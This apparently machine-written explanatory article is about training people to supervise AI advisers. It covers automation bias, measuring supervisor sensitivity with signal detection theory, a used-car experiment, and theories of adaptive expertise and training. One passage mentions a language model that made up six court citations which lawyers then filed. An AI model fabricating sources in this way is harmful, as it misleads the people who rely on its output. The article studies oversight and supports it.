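# Training people to supervise AI advisers: what research on adaptive skill and expertise implies

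## What supervising an AI adviser involves and how improvement is measured

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an answer or action to a person, who may accept, change or reject it. The supervisor is the person who makes that choice and is responsible for the result. Examples of supervisors include a dermatologist who reads a program's assessment of a photograph of a mole before deciding on a biopsy, and a programmer who reads through code from a language model before adding it to a product.

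The law increasingly requires people to supervise AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. It is harder to determine what the training should contain and whether it works. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades studying pilots and plant operators who supervise ordinary automation. Expertise researchers study how people become good at difficult judgement, and one school among them treats adaptive skill as central. Adaptive skill means making timely changes to one's understanding, plans, methods or goals when the situation changes. More recently, experimenters have tested how people handle advice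 from AI itself. Results from one of these fields may not hold in another, because cockpit alarms and language models go wrong in different ways.

### The adviser and the supervisor

Most experiments on AI advice use a design from psychology called the judge-advisor system, in which one party advises and the other decides. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments of this kind. In the more common version, participants answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. In the other version, they see the advice from the start, so researchers can't tell what they would have answered without it. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, which limits what we can conclude about radiologists or engineers.

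Oversight in real organisations covers more than the single case that the supervisor of an AI adviser works on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition covers the work of developers who watch for drift over many cases and compliance officers who can demand retraining. The paper sets out three standards for effective oversight, in rising order of difficulty. The first is that the human can take over when the system fails. The second is that the human can spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is that human and system together do better than either would alone.

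That highest standard is hard to meet because developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, and the same experts then supervise them (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*). A supervisor may therefore be less accurate than the adviser on average and still have to recognise the cases in which the adviser is wrong.

### How supervision goes wrong

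Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads people to make commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in one experiment. They studied an older form of automation, pop-up alerts, so the findings may not carry over to AI advisers. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For some patients the system correctly flagged that drug, for some it checked nothing, and for some it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

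Without any alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. When a faulty system failed to flag it, they missed it in 77.8% (an omission error). They left out a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts, and in 64.3% when a false alert flagged it (a commission error). The students made these errors even though the experimenters had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong, told them to always double-check, and provided a standard drug reference within the system. Correct alerts cut the share of missed dangers to 8.3%, a benefit the students would have lost if they had been taught to ignore alerts.

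Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less fully than its reliability calls for. For example, a pharmacist's software might miss one bad interaction in twenty, but after some months without trouble the pharmacist checks only one prescription in two hundred by hand. On a day when the software misses nothing, this complacency does no harm and does not show up in a record of outcomes. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The review also concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, but later process-control experiments cast some doubt on this.

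Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe what a person does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from the feeling of trust, since people who are short of time may rely on a system they distrust. Its examples of over-reliance include lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

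Under-reliance gets less attention but can be the larger problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people's first answers disagreed with the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. People therefore wrongly kept their own answer in roughly 14% of all cases and wrongly switched to the AI's in fewer than 3%.

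### Why a count of overrides proves nothing

A rise in overrides after training doesn't by itself show that people have become better at supervising an AI adviser. If hospital staff override the adviser twice as often after training, they may have learned to recognise bad advice. They may equally have learned to distrust all advice, and now reject more good recommendations along with the bad ones.

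Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skill, point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. Someone who rejected every recommendation would get full marks. Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement with the AI is no better as a measure, because it lumps together people who followed good advice and people who followed bad advice.

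The remedy comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people detect a faint signal in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to human oversight, and Berger and colleagues built on that approach. In this model, every recommendation raises some doubt in the supervisor's mind. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average than right ones, but some good advice looks odd and some bad advice looks fine. The supervisor overrides a recommendation whenever doubt passes a threshold.

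Two separate quantities then describe the supervisor. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor tells wrong advice from right advice, or how far apart the two averages of doubt lie. Caution is how readily the supervisor overrides advice, whether it is right or wrong, and it depends on where the threshold sits. If both kinds of doubt follow a bell curve with the same spread, both quantities can be worked out from two observed rates:

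d′ = z(share of wrong advice overridden) − z(share of right advice overridden)

caution = ½ × [z(share of wrong advice overridden) + z(share of right advice overridden)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") is the usual symbol for sensitivity, and z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the supervisor overrides good and bad advice at the same rate and might as well toss a coin. A higher value on the caution scale means more overriding across the board. (Peh and colleagues write the caution formula with the opposite sign.)

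### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an AI adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, an override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. One supervisor has had no training, one has had training that only raised suspicion, and one has had training that improved discrimination between right and wrong answers.

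| | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Right advice overridden (of 80) | All overrides | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6 | 8 | 14 | 78 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| More suspicious | 10 | 18 | 28 | 72 | 0.76 | −0.38 |
| Better at discriminating | 12 | 8 | 20 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | – | – |

The untrained supervisor overrides 30% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice, so d′ is −0.52 minus −1.28, or 0.76. Suspicion training raises the rates to 50% and 22.5%, which leaves d′ unchanged and reduces the number of correct decisions from 78 to 72. A training department could still report this as an improvement, because the supervisor catches four more errors and makes twice as many overrides. Discrimination training raises the override rate for wrong advice to 60% and leaves the rate for right advice at 10%. This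 doubles d′ and brings the number of correct decisions to 84, the only result in the table that beats the AI working alone.

The combined score is the AI's 80, plus the number of wrong recommendations the supervisor overrode, minus the number of right ones overridden. A supervisor therefore improves on the AI's score only if more than half of the overrides are justified. In this example, only six of the untrained supervisor's fourteen overrides were.

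An untrained supervisor could hardly do better just by choosing a different level of caution. With a d′ of 0.76, the best possible threshold gives an expected total of about 80.4 and means overriding only two or three recommendations in a hundred. At a d′ of 1.53, the best expected total rises to about 85. When sensitivity is low and the AI is usually right, the supervisor does best by rarely overriding it, and therefore adds little.

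The two kinds of mistake often differ in how much harm they do, although the discussion so far has treated them as equal. A missed cancer, for example, is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The suspicious supervisor lets four fewer errors through than the untrained one but makes ten more needless overrides, so suspicion training is worthwhile if a missed error is more than two and a half times as harmful as a needless override. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the stakes. Higher sensitivity helps whatever the stakes are, so a claim that training has taught people to supervise an AI should rest on evidence of higher sensitivity.

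The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing study clearly had some ability to tell false alerts from true ones, but their caution was low. They overrode 35.7% of the false alerts and 8.3% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a caution of about −0.9. They were very reluctant to override any alert, so they let most of the false ones through.

The measure requires cases where someone knows whether the advice was right, but language models often produce answers that are partly right. On open-ended tasks, rejecting wrong advice also does not always lead to a right answer, since a doctor may replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Small tests can also produce perfect scores, which make z infinite. The standard correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, adds half a case to the count of errors caught and one to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6. Even the 100-case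 test above would estimate one person's d′ with a standard error of about 0.35, so an apparent doubling from 0.76 to 1.53 in a single trainee could be luck. A trial of training therefore needs many people, or many cases of wrong advice, to give reliable results.

### Used cars and two-part advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had settled the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right in 75% of them.

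The AI was multi-modal, meaning that its overall verdict drew on both photographs and technical details. The researchers also had it give one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the technical details alone. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, and others also saw these two partial verdicts. Half of each group also got written explanations. The researchers hoped that when the partial verdicts conflicted, people who saw them would realize the overall verdict might be wrong.

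Across the whole experiment, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. These shares are hard to compare because the advice was correct in 75% of trials and incorrect in only 25%. Dividing each share by the matching percentage shows that participants overrode 27.7% of correct recommendations and 38.8% of incorrect ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.31, less than half that of the untrained supervisor in the constructed example. The same conversion gives the following results for each display.

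| What participants saw | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions | d′ | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.30 | −0.31 |
| Plus partial verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 28% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Partial verdicts and explanations | 23% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

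Correct decisions rise from the first row to the last because the fuller displays made people more likely to follow the AI, not better at supervising it. Participants with the fullest display overrode less of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and since the AI was right three times out of four, this led to more correct decisions. Caution clearly dropped, but the differences in d′ are no bigger than chance would produce with about 240 wrong recommendations per display. Mishra and colleagues, using a different method, also conclude that the displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. In all four groups, people did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%.

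When the partial verdicts on the photographs and details agreed, showing this to people cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. But the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing. Such warnings could still help where conflict predicts errors, which it did not in this experiment. Participants also never found out whether their decisions were right, so they could not learn which cues to trust. The experiment changed only what was on the screen, and participants received no training in how to use it.

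### What training could change

If a better display does not raise sensitivity, the improvement has to come from the supervisor. Training might change the supervisor's knowledge of the task, knowledge of the particular AI, and habits of checking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws part of this distinction, noting that the overseers of AI systems are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures.

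A supervisor who knows the task can form an independent view of the case. Among the used-car buyers, those who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice. But in the larger body of data from Berger and colleagues, people who did well without AI also did well with it, yet were not systematically better than weaker performers at telling good advice from bad. Doing a job well and judging advice about it may be partly separate skills.

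Knowing the particular AI means having a mental model of how it behaves and where it fails. In the used-car experiment, verdicts based on photographs tended towards "reasonable". A participant who knew that could have given little weight to a photograph-based "reasonable" and taken a photograph-based "overpriced" more seriously. Nobody told the participants this, and they got no feedback from which they could learn it. Such knowledge applies to only one system and may become outdated when the developer updates that system.

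Whether a supervisor looks for evidence at all depends on their checking habits. The medical students had access to a reliable drug reference and were told to use it, but most of them still followed the false alerts. A warning to be careful may only make a supervisor more cautious, as in the second row of the worked example, whereas a check that turns up new evidence about the case can raise sensitivity. The supervisor also has to understand that evidence. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

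## The theory that adaptive skill is the core of expertise

People who look at all the evidence and still follow wrong advice have failed to change their minds about what is going on. One school of expertise researchers holds that the ability to do this separates experts from everyone else. They also offer principles for training it, though they admit that the evidence is thin.

### Gardeners and farmers

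The idea began with Hatano and Inagaki (1984), two Japanese psychologists studying how children become skilled through everyday experience. *Two Courses of Expertise* distinguished routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts perform familiar kinds of task quickly and accurately. The paper's example is an amateur gardener who follows instructions to grow African violets in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. With enough repetition the gardener becomes very good at this, but the skill works only while the greenhouse and the materials stay the same.

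Hatano and Inagaki's example of an adaptive expert is a farmer who has grown rice or corn in open fields for years. The farmer has seen how plants respond to odd weather and disease, can cope with an unfamiliar season, and can advise less experienced neighbours. Hatano and Inagaki attribute this ability to conceptual knowledge, which means understanding what the plant is like and why each step of the procedure works. People with this knowledge can explain the procedure, or at least judge which variations would work, and can modify it when conditions change. When the procedure stops working, people who lack this knowledge can only try things at random or make small adjustments.

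To build this knowledge, a person needs to see which things change together and to have a rough model for choosing which of the many possible factors to watch. The model often comes from an analogy. Hatano and Inagaki quote a five-year-old who had tried to grow a flower and compared her results with her friends'. She concluded that flowers are like people, who collapse if they eat nothing and fall ill if they eat too much. This analogy lets her predict that overfeeding a flower will harm it, even though it is poor botany.

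They proposed three conditions that favour adaptive over routine expertise. The work has to contain some natural variation, so that the standard procedure sometimes fails. The stakes have to be low enough for people to experiment. And the people around the learner have to value understanding over speed. They supported the second condition with their own experiment, in which college students translated a letter from English. Students who expected an evaluation spent longer on the task and looked up more words, but did less to spell out meanings that a reader would have to infer.

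Hatano and Inagaki also suspected that when modern technology takes variation out of a job, workers lose the chance to learn why its methods work. They offered this as a prediction for others to test and called the evidence on what separates the two kinds of expert "scanty".

The later evidence is suggestive at best. *Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes a small study by Barnett and Koslowski in which business consultants solved unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant better than restaurant managers did. The managers stuck to their own experiences, while the consultants used broad ideas such as the target market. Paletz and colleagues themselves studied the science team of NASA's 2004 Mars rovers, which cut its daily planning meetings from 8.5 hours to between 2 and 2.5 hours within 90 days. Measures of the team's routine and adaptive expertise both rose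 over time, but neither predicted the other. The researchers took this as a sign that the two are distinct, though a missing correlation in one team's records is weak support for that conclusion.

### The 2018 review and its definition

Ward, Gore and colleagues (2018) made the boldest version of the claim in *Adaptive Skill as The Conditio Sine Qua Non of Expertise*, arguing that there is no expertise without adaptive skill. They started from 1,995 abstracts, kept 140 publications that dealt explicitly with expertise and adaptation, and drew on a project they had completed for the UK Ministry of Defence. They found that the literature was mostly conceptual, with few data on adaptive skill. Whole School SEND's *Adaptive Skill* (2021), a commentary on the review for teachers, adds that most of the existing data concerned the transfer of knowledge to new tasks, a related but different subject.

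Ward, Schraagen and colleagues (2019) quote and defend the theory's definition of adaptive skill in *Reflections on the Study of Expertise and Its Implications for Tomorrow's World*. In plain words, people show adaptive skill when they change their approach in time, either because the situation has changed or because they realise that they can no longer meet its demands as planned. The change must also let them succeed, either at their original aim or at a compatible one that now makes more sense.

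Because the definition includes success, a researcher can't identify adaptive skill from a single event without knowing the outcome, and a lucky change of course would look the same as a skilled one. The definition also leaves out people who change course when they shouldn't. To show skill, researchers would have to count these unnecessary changes too, just as they have to count needless overrides of AI advice.

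The review brings together four older theories. Two describe what people do when a situation surprises them, and the other two are about how people learn to do it.

### Replacing a frame

The first theory is the data/frame account of sensemaking, which is the effort to understand events that have stopped making sense. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, observe that people always approach events with some perspective, however minimal, which they call a frame. A frame can be a story, a map, a diagnosis or anything else that links separate facts into an explanation. The facts suggest a frame, and the frame determines which facts a person looks for and what counts as a fact.

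An invented case shows the steps. A man of 60 comes to an emergency department with chest pain and sweating. An AI adviser reads his heart tracing, blood test and notes, and recommends treating him for a heart attack with blood thinners and a procedure to reopen a blocked artery. The advice is plausible but wrong, because the man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and blood thinners could make him bleed to death. His tracing looks like that of a heart attack because the tear has reached the opening of an artery that feeds the heart.

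The doctor adopts the AI's frame, which explains the pain, the sweating and the tracing. The doctor also uses it to decide what to ask next, such as whether the man smokes and whether his father had heart trouble. Hutton (2019), in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*, calls this step elaborating the frame. Then a nurse reports that the man's blood pressure is 160 in the right arm and 118 in the left. A heart attack doesn't explain this gap, but the doctor will notice the anomaly only if they expect the two readings to be close.

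The gap alone doesn't show that the frame is wrong, since the nurse may have put one cuff on badly. The doctor could keep the frame for that reason, and in many patients this would be correct. Here the doctor questions the frame by measuring again, and the gap is still there. The doctor then asks how the pain started. The man says it came on at full strength in an instant and goes through to his back.

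The doctor now compares two frames. A heart attack would explain the tracing but not the blood pressure or the onset of the pain, while a dissection would explain all three. The doctor switches to the dissection frame, withholds the blood thinners and orders an urgent scan of the aorta. The new frame is still only the best available explanation, and the scan could prove it wrong.

According to Hutton, people stop making sense of a situation once the facts and the frame fit. This suggests that a doctor with a good AI adviser may stop looking before the nurse takes the second reading, because the adviser supplies a frame that already fits most of the facts. The model's developers did not have AI diagnoses in mind.

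Researchers built the model on interviews and scenarios. In one study, military information officers worked through reports about a complicated situation and explained what they thought was happening. Experts and novices used similar strategies, but the experts found more connections between the reports and more implications for what to do. Other material came from people who had got lost while navigating and found their way again. Hutton reports that researchers have done little since to validate the model.

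If experts and novices reason in the same way and differ in what they know, teaching people a general habit of questioning their assumptions may achieve little. In the invented case, the doctor avoids a mistake by knowing that blood pressure should be similar in both arms and that a dissection can look like a heart attack.

### Changing the goal as well as the plan

The second theory deals with action. Klein coined the word "flexecution", short for flexible execution, for when people change their goals because of what they discover while carrying out a plan. *Flexecution as a Paradigm for Replanning, Part 1* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with ordinary replanning, in which people look for another way to reach the same goal.

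The emergency doctor's first goal was to reopen a blocked artery as fast as possible. Once a dissection seems likely, the goal is to lower the man's blood pressure and get him to a surgeon alive. A doctor who changed only the method might look for a safer blood thinner, which would still be the wrong treatment. Klein's model also allows for goals that stay in the background until events make them more important. Doctors always try to avoid causing a bleed, but this comes second to restoring blood flow when they treat a heart attack and has to come first when they suspect a dissection.

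The evidence for flexecution comes mainly from a small group of researchers who observed and interviewed military planning teams. Hutton calls the lack of outside validation its key limitation. One practical reason is that few simulations are complex enough, or run long enough, to force people to change their goals and then deal with the results. Robert Hoffman, a co-author of the 2018 review, later merged flexecution with the data/frame account into a single model in which understanding and action continually revise each other.

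### Learning flexibly and unlearning

Rand Spiro and colleagues' cognitive flexibility theory concerns how people should store knowledge to use it in unfamiliar situations. As Whole School SEND summarise it, knowledge learned in only one form is useful only in situations that resemble the original lesson. The theory also describes a "reductive tendency" to simplify complicated things, for example by treating interacting things as separate. A medical student who learned heart attack and dissection as separate entries in a list, each with its own signs, may assume that a patient has one or the other, but in the invented patient the dissection produces the signs of a heart attack.

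Spiro's remedy is to teach through many varied cases, look at each from several angles, and return to old cases later, when learners can see things they missed the first time. He wants learners to pay more attention to how cases differ and less to how they resemble each other.

Cognitive transformation theory is about people who already have a working understanding and need a better one. In *Cognitive Transformation Theory*, Klein and Baxter (2006) argue that a learner has to give up one set of beliefs about causes before adopting a better one, and they compare this to a snake shedding its skin. They reject the common idea that learning means adding knowledge to a storehouse. In their view, learning happens in jumps, and the smooth learning curves in textbooks come from averaging many people who each jumped at a different time.

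The obstacle is the "knowledge shield", the arguments people use to explain away facts that contradict their beliefs. The doctor in the invented case could have argued that older patients often have slightly different pressures in their two arms, that nurses are in a hurry, or that the AI is usually right about heart attacks. Experts have more of these arguments and make them more convincingly, so Klein and Baxter expect flawed beliefs to become harder to correct as skill grows. They also predict that some new skills will be easier to teach to weaker trainees than to stronger ones.

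Klein and Baxter also explain why feedback alone may not help. Learners need a good mental model to understand feedback that contradicts their current one, but they need feedback to develop the good model. Klein and Baxter propose letting people fail safely. They describe a two-day course in which managers ran a simulation of their own business, designed to make them fail in the same ways as in real life. On the second day, the managers tried again with new ideas. Klein and Baxter offer this as an example of unlearning in practice, but say they know of no research on unlearning in individuals.

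The theories differ on how a teacher should handle wrong beliefs. Klein and Baxter want trainees to lose confidence in their wrong beliefs first. Spiro and his colleague Paul Feltovich, according to Whole School SEND, think that simply unlearning misconceptions doesn't help and that teachers should present the full complexity from the start. A course designer has to choose between these approaches. The first suits experienced doctors who already have firm habits, and the second suits students, but nobody in this literature has compared the two on a supervision task.

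### Six principles for training

Ward and colleagues, who had military commanders in mind, derived six training principles from studies of experts who had to adapt. The right-hand column below illustrates each principle for doctors who use an AI adviser for chest pain. These illustrations do not come from the review.

| Principle | Aim | What a trainer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility-focused feedback | Overcome rigid thinking | Comment on when and why the trainee changed the diagnosis, as well as on the final answer |
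| Concept-case coupling | Show how a concept varies from one situation to another | Teach dissection through five patients in whom it looks different |
| Case-proficiency scaling | Stretch the trainee's skill with support | Have a senior doctor choose cases just beyond what the trainee can manage alone, and gradually withdraw the hints |
| Tough-case time compression | Give practice on a bank of cases of varying difficulty | Collect rare cases, so that the trainee meets in a week what a hospital sees in years |
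| Complexity preservation | Avoid teaching oversimplified relationships | Leave in the irrelevant findings, the late test results and the conflicting goals |
| Active reflection | Improve trainees' sense of what they know and don't know | Ask for a confidence rating before revealing the answer, then go over the cases where confidence was misplaced |

A bank of tough cases for training people to supervise AI advice could easily become a bank of AI errors, since errors are what people remember and report. Trainees who saw only wrong advice might just become more suspicious, so the bank also needs cases in which the AI was right but looked wrong, such as a rare diagnosis that a sensible doctor would have dismissed.

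Feedback is the other difficulty. Klein and Baxter cite research in which constant feedback from an instructor sped up learning during the course but hindered transfer afterwards, because trainees never learned to look for feedback themselves. An emergency doctor often sends a patient to another ward and never hears the final diagnosis. A course that always reveals the answer at once prepares doctors badly for this, so a trainer might have them work out what later evidence would settle the case and how to obtain it.

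Ward and colleagues call the principles empirically based. That fairly describes their origin, but it doesn't mean that a course built on them works. Knowing what experts do is different from knowing how novices become experts, and the 2019 chapter concedes that much of what researchers know about how experts learn comes from traditional measures of expertise or from studies of non-experts such as undergraduates.

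### The case for deliberate practice

The main rival to the adaptive school is the work of the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe its central rule, which is that researchers should study expertise through objective measures of performance on standardised tasks that represent the real job, rather than through credentials, education or raters' opinions. On this view, an expert is someone whose performance is reliably superior.

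This rule excludes many supposed experts. Hatano, Ericsson and Hoffman wrote a pair of encyclopedia entries that cover both schools. The entry on expertise reports that psychotherapists do not get better results with longer training or more experience. Further professional experience doesn't improve doctors' diagnosis of common diseases either. Ericsson attributed the difference between people who improve and people who don't to deliberate practice, which means activities designed, usually by a teacher, solely to improve a specific part of performance. The best of the expert musicians he studied had practised alone for about 10,000 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 5,000 for the least accomplished experts and 2,000 for serious amateur pianists. These figures show that practice and achievement are correlated, but not how much of the difference practice caused, because nobody assigned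 the musicians to practise.

From this position, the adaptive school looks weak in three ways. First, it has no agreed test of adaptive skill, so it can't show that any course improves that skill. Second, skill transfers poorly. Chess masters remember ordinary chess positions far better than other people, but not other kinds of material. Hatano found the same with abacus masters, who could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards but remembered letters and the names of fruit no better than anyone else. If skill is that narrow, there may be no general ability to adapt that a course could teach. Third, the theory may be unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia entry, deliberate practice gives experts detailed mental representations of their field, which already let them adapt to changing circumstances. Adaptive skill would then be part of ordinary expertise at a high level, and people would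 gain it through more and better practice.

On this view, a course for supervisors of AI would look simple. The trainer would collect cases with known answers, have trainees accept or override the AI's advice on each, work with them on whatever they got wrong, and test them on new cases of the same kind.

A further challenge comes partly from Klein, who co-developed most of the adaptive school's theories. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, who is best known for his research on errors of judgement, published a joint paper on when to trust an experienced person's intuition. They agreed on two conditions, which apply however confident the person is. The surroundings must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback.

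Fire commanders are a common example of people whose intuition works. In the study that established Klein's reputation, researchers examined 156 decisions by experienced commanders. Hutton reports that the commanders compared options in only 12% of these decisions. In about 80%, they recognised the situation as similar to an earlier one and did what had worked before.

The conditions are compatible with Hatano and Inagaki's view that variation makes experts adaptive. People need variation to find out how things work, but they can only find this out if things work in a regular way. For example, a farmer's weather varies from year to year, while plants respond to drought in much the same way.

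A supervisor of AI may meet the conditions for reliable intuition in one kind of judgement but not in another. A dermatologist gets a laboratory result for every mole she has removed, and the nature of moles does not change from year to year. But when she and the AI agree that a mole is harmless, nobody removes it, and she may never learn that both were wrong. The developer can also change any pattern in the AI's mistakes with an update. Her intuition about moles could therefore deserve trust while her intuition about when to doubt the AI does not.

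### How the adaptive school replies

Ward and colleagues concede some of this in the 2019 chapter. They agree that regular environments help expertise develop and that experts' ability to adapt does not extend to unrelated fields. They claim that experts adapt better than non-experts within their own field, and they describe this as an open empirical question. This claim is much more modest than the slogan in the title of the 2018 review, and easier to defend. They also say that researchers in this area may have lost theoretical depth in their eagerness to study realistic work.

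Proponents of this theory object mainly to the fields that Ericsson's followers chose to study. These were mostly music, sport, chess and science, where it is fairly easy to say who performs better. Most jobs have no such clear measure of performance, and many people, such as military officers, change posts long before they have had ten years of practice. In those jobs, the better performer can even score lower on a standard test. Someone who abandons the set procedure because it no longer fits, and reaches a result that is merely good enough, scores badly on a test of how well people carry out the procedure.

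Ward and colleagues recommend replacing the single test with a combination of evidence, including career interviews, performance on several familiar tasks, and detailed interviews about how an expert handled past cases. Klein adds the respect of colleagues, which is close to what Ericsson's rule was meant to exclude. Ward and colleagues admit that adaptive skill is likely to be far harder to measure than to train.

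This defence is persuasive for a battlefield commander, whose decisions cannot be checked against a correct answer, but less persuasive for many supervisors of AI advice. A scan or an operation eventually shows whether the man had a dissection, and a laboratory test shows whether the mole was cancer. Where such answers exist, a trainer can test supervisors as Ericsson wanted, and can also satisfy the adaptive school by including unfamiliar cases. If people trained on the six principles did no better on those cases than people who spent the same hours on ordinary practice with feedback, trainers would have little reason to use the separate theory.

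### What the theorists say about AI, and what others must infer

The school developed its ideas for purposes other than supervising AI. *Developing adaptive performance skills for agile C2* (Hutton, Ward and colleagues, 2017) is about military commanders and their staff ("C2" is short for command and control). The studies behind the models involved firefighters, nurses, officers and planners, none of whom was judging an AI's advice.

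A few remarks bear directly on AI. Hoffman presented his combined model in a 2013 paper on trust in automation. In the 2019 chapter, Ward and colleagues repeat a warning from Hoffman and a colleague about technology that filters and combines data and then presents the user with a finished understanding. They consider this misguided because experts search for information based on an understanding they have formed themselves. The chapter also recommends training that does not leave this understanding entirely to technology. These are thoughtful opinions, but the chapter reports no experiment to support them.

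The rest is inference, and it has one gap. The 2018 definition refers to an altered situation, but often nothing has changed when an AI adviser is wrong. The man had a dissection both before and after the AI read his tracing. The doctor has to notice that the frame the AI supplied never fitted, which may be harder than noticing that a familiar situation has changed, because there is no moment of change to notice.

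It seems reasonable to infer that supervisors should form their own view before they see the AI's answer, so that they have expectations the advice could violate. But the theory of knowledge shields suggests that doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis may defend it by explaining away correct advice from an AI. Knowledge shields may be one reason people in Berger and colleagues' data so often kept their own wrong answers, though a low opinion of AI could have the same effect.

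## Training adaptive skill with hard cases, expert comparison and questioning

Educators have turned these ideas into training in several ways. Spiro's group built software that takes learners through the same cases repeatedly from different angles. Klein's group has trainees compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. More recently, three medical educators wrote a framework of questions for senior doctors to ask trainees who have used AI. This framework is the only one of the three methods designed for AI advice, and it also seems to be the only one that nobody has tested.

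### Citizen Kane in pieces

In *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992) first examined what goes wrong when students reach advanced material. They found more than a dozen serious errors shared by most of the medical students they tested, and traced each one to some kind of oversimplification. Some of the habits behind these errors had helped the students earlier. For example, a single analogy helps a beginner grasp a topic but later gets in the way of a better understanding.

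They correct a misleading analogy by adding others. For muscle, they use a rowing crew to show how the fibres produce force, a turnbuckle to show how the ends pull towards the middle, and a woven finger trap to show how the elastic casing behaves. A student who knows all three is less likely to mistake one of them for a complete explanation.

Spiro and colleagues designed the method for what they call ill-structured domains, which are irregular as well as complicated. The front of the Old Executive Office Building is complicated but regular, so anyone who learns the pattern knows the whole front. In ill-structured domains such as medicine or history, few rules cover most cases, typical examples often mislead, and the same fact can mean different things in different contexts. A history textbook might put Freud in a chapter on irrationality, beside the uncertainty principle in physics. Its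 readers would then miss his connection to mass advertising, which also involves influences that people are unaware of.

A hypertext lets learners jump between linked pieces of material instead of following one order. The group's program KANE uses this format for the film *Citizen Kane*, about a newspaper owner whose early promise comes to nothing. It divides the film into short scenes and labels each with its themes, such as "Wealth Corrupts" or "Outsized Ambition". When a learner picks a theme, KANE plays only the scenes with that theme and shows a comment on what it means in each. Learners can also search for scenes that combine several themes.

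Suppose a student has to explain why Kane never achieved his ambitions. In one scene Kane plans to make his paper great by printing a declaration of principles, and his colleague Bernstein warns him not to make promises he won't keep. The student also remembers Kane saying that he might have been a great man if he had not been so rich. A search for ambition, principle and wealth together brings up a party scene in which Bernstein presses Kane to promise to buy statues in Europe. Kane promises, then adds that nobody should expect him to keep his promises. Viewed next to the scene about the declaration, this exchange suggests that wealth has destroyed the principles that were supposed to make Kane great, though it seems trivial in the normal order of the film.

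The order of the cases also matters. Spiro and colleagues recommend that each new case partly overlap with the ones just before it. Learners generalise too much after a run of near-identical cases, and they conclude that every case is unique after a run of unrelated ones.

The group tested the approach in two comparisons. In one, some learners read texts that paired the cases differently on each reading, while others read the same content in a conventional order. In the other, some learners used one of the hypertexts, while others saw the same content on a computer without the theory's main features. In both, the learners who had revisited the cases from several angles were better at applying what they had learned to new tasks.

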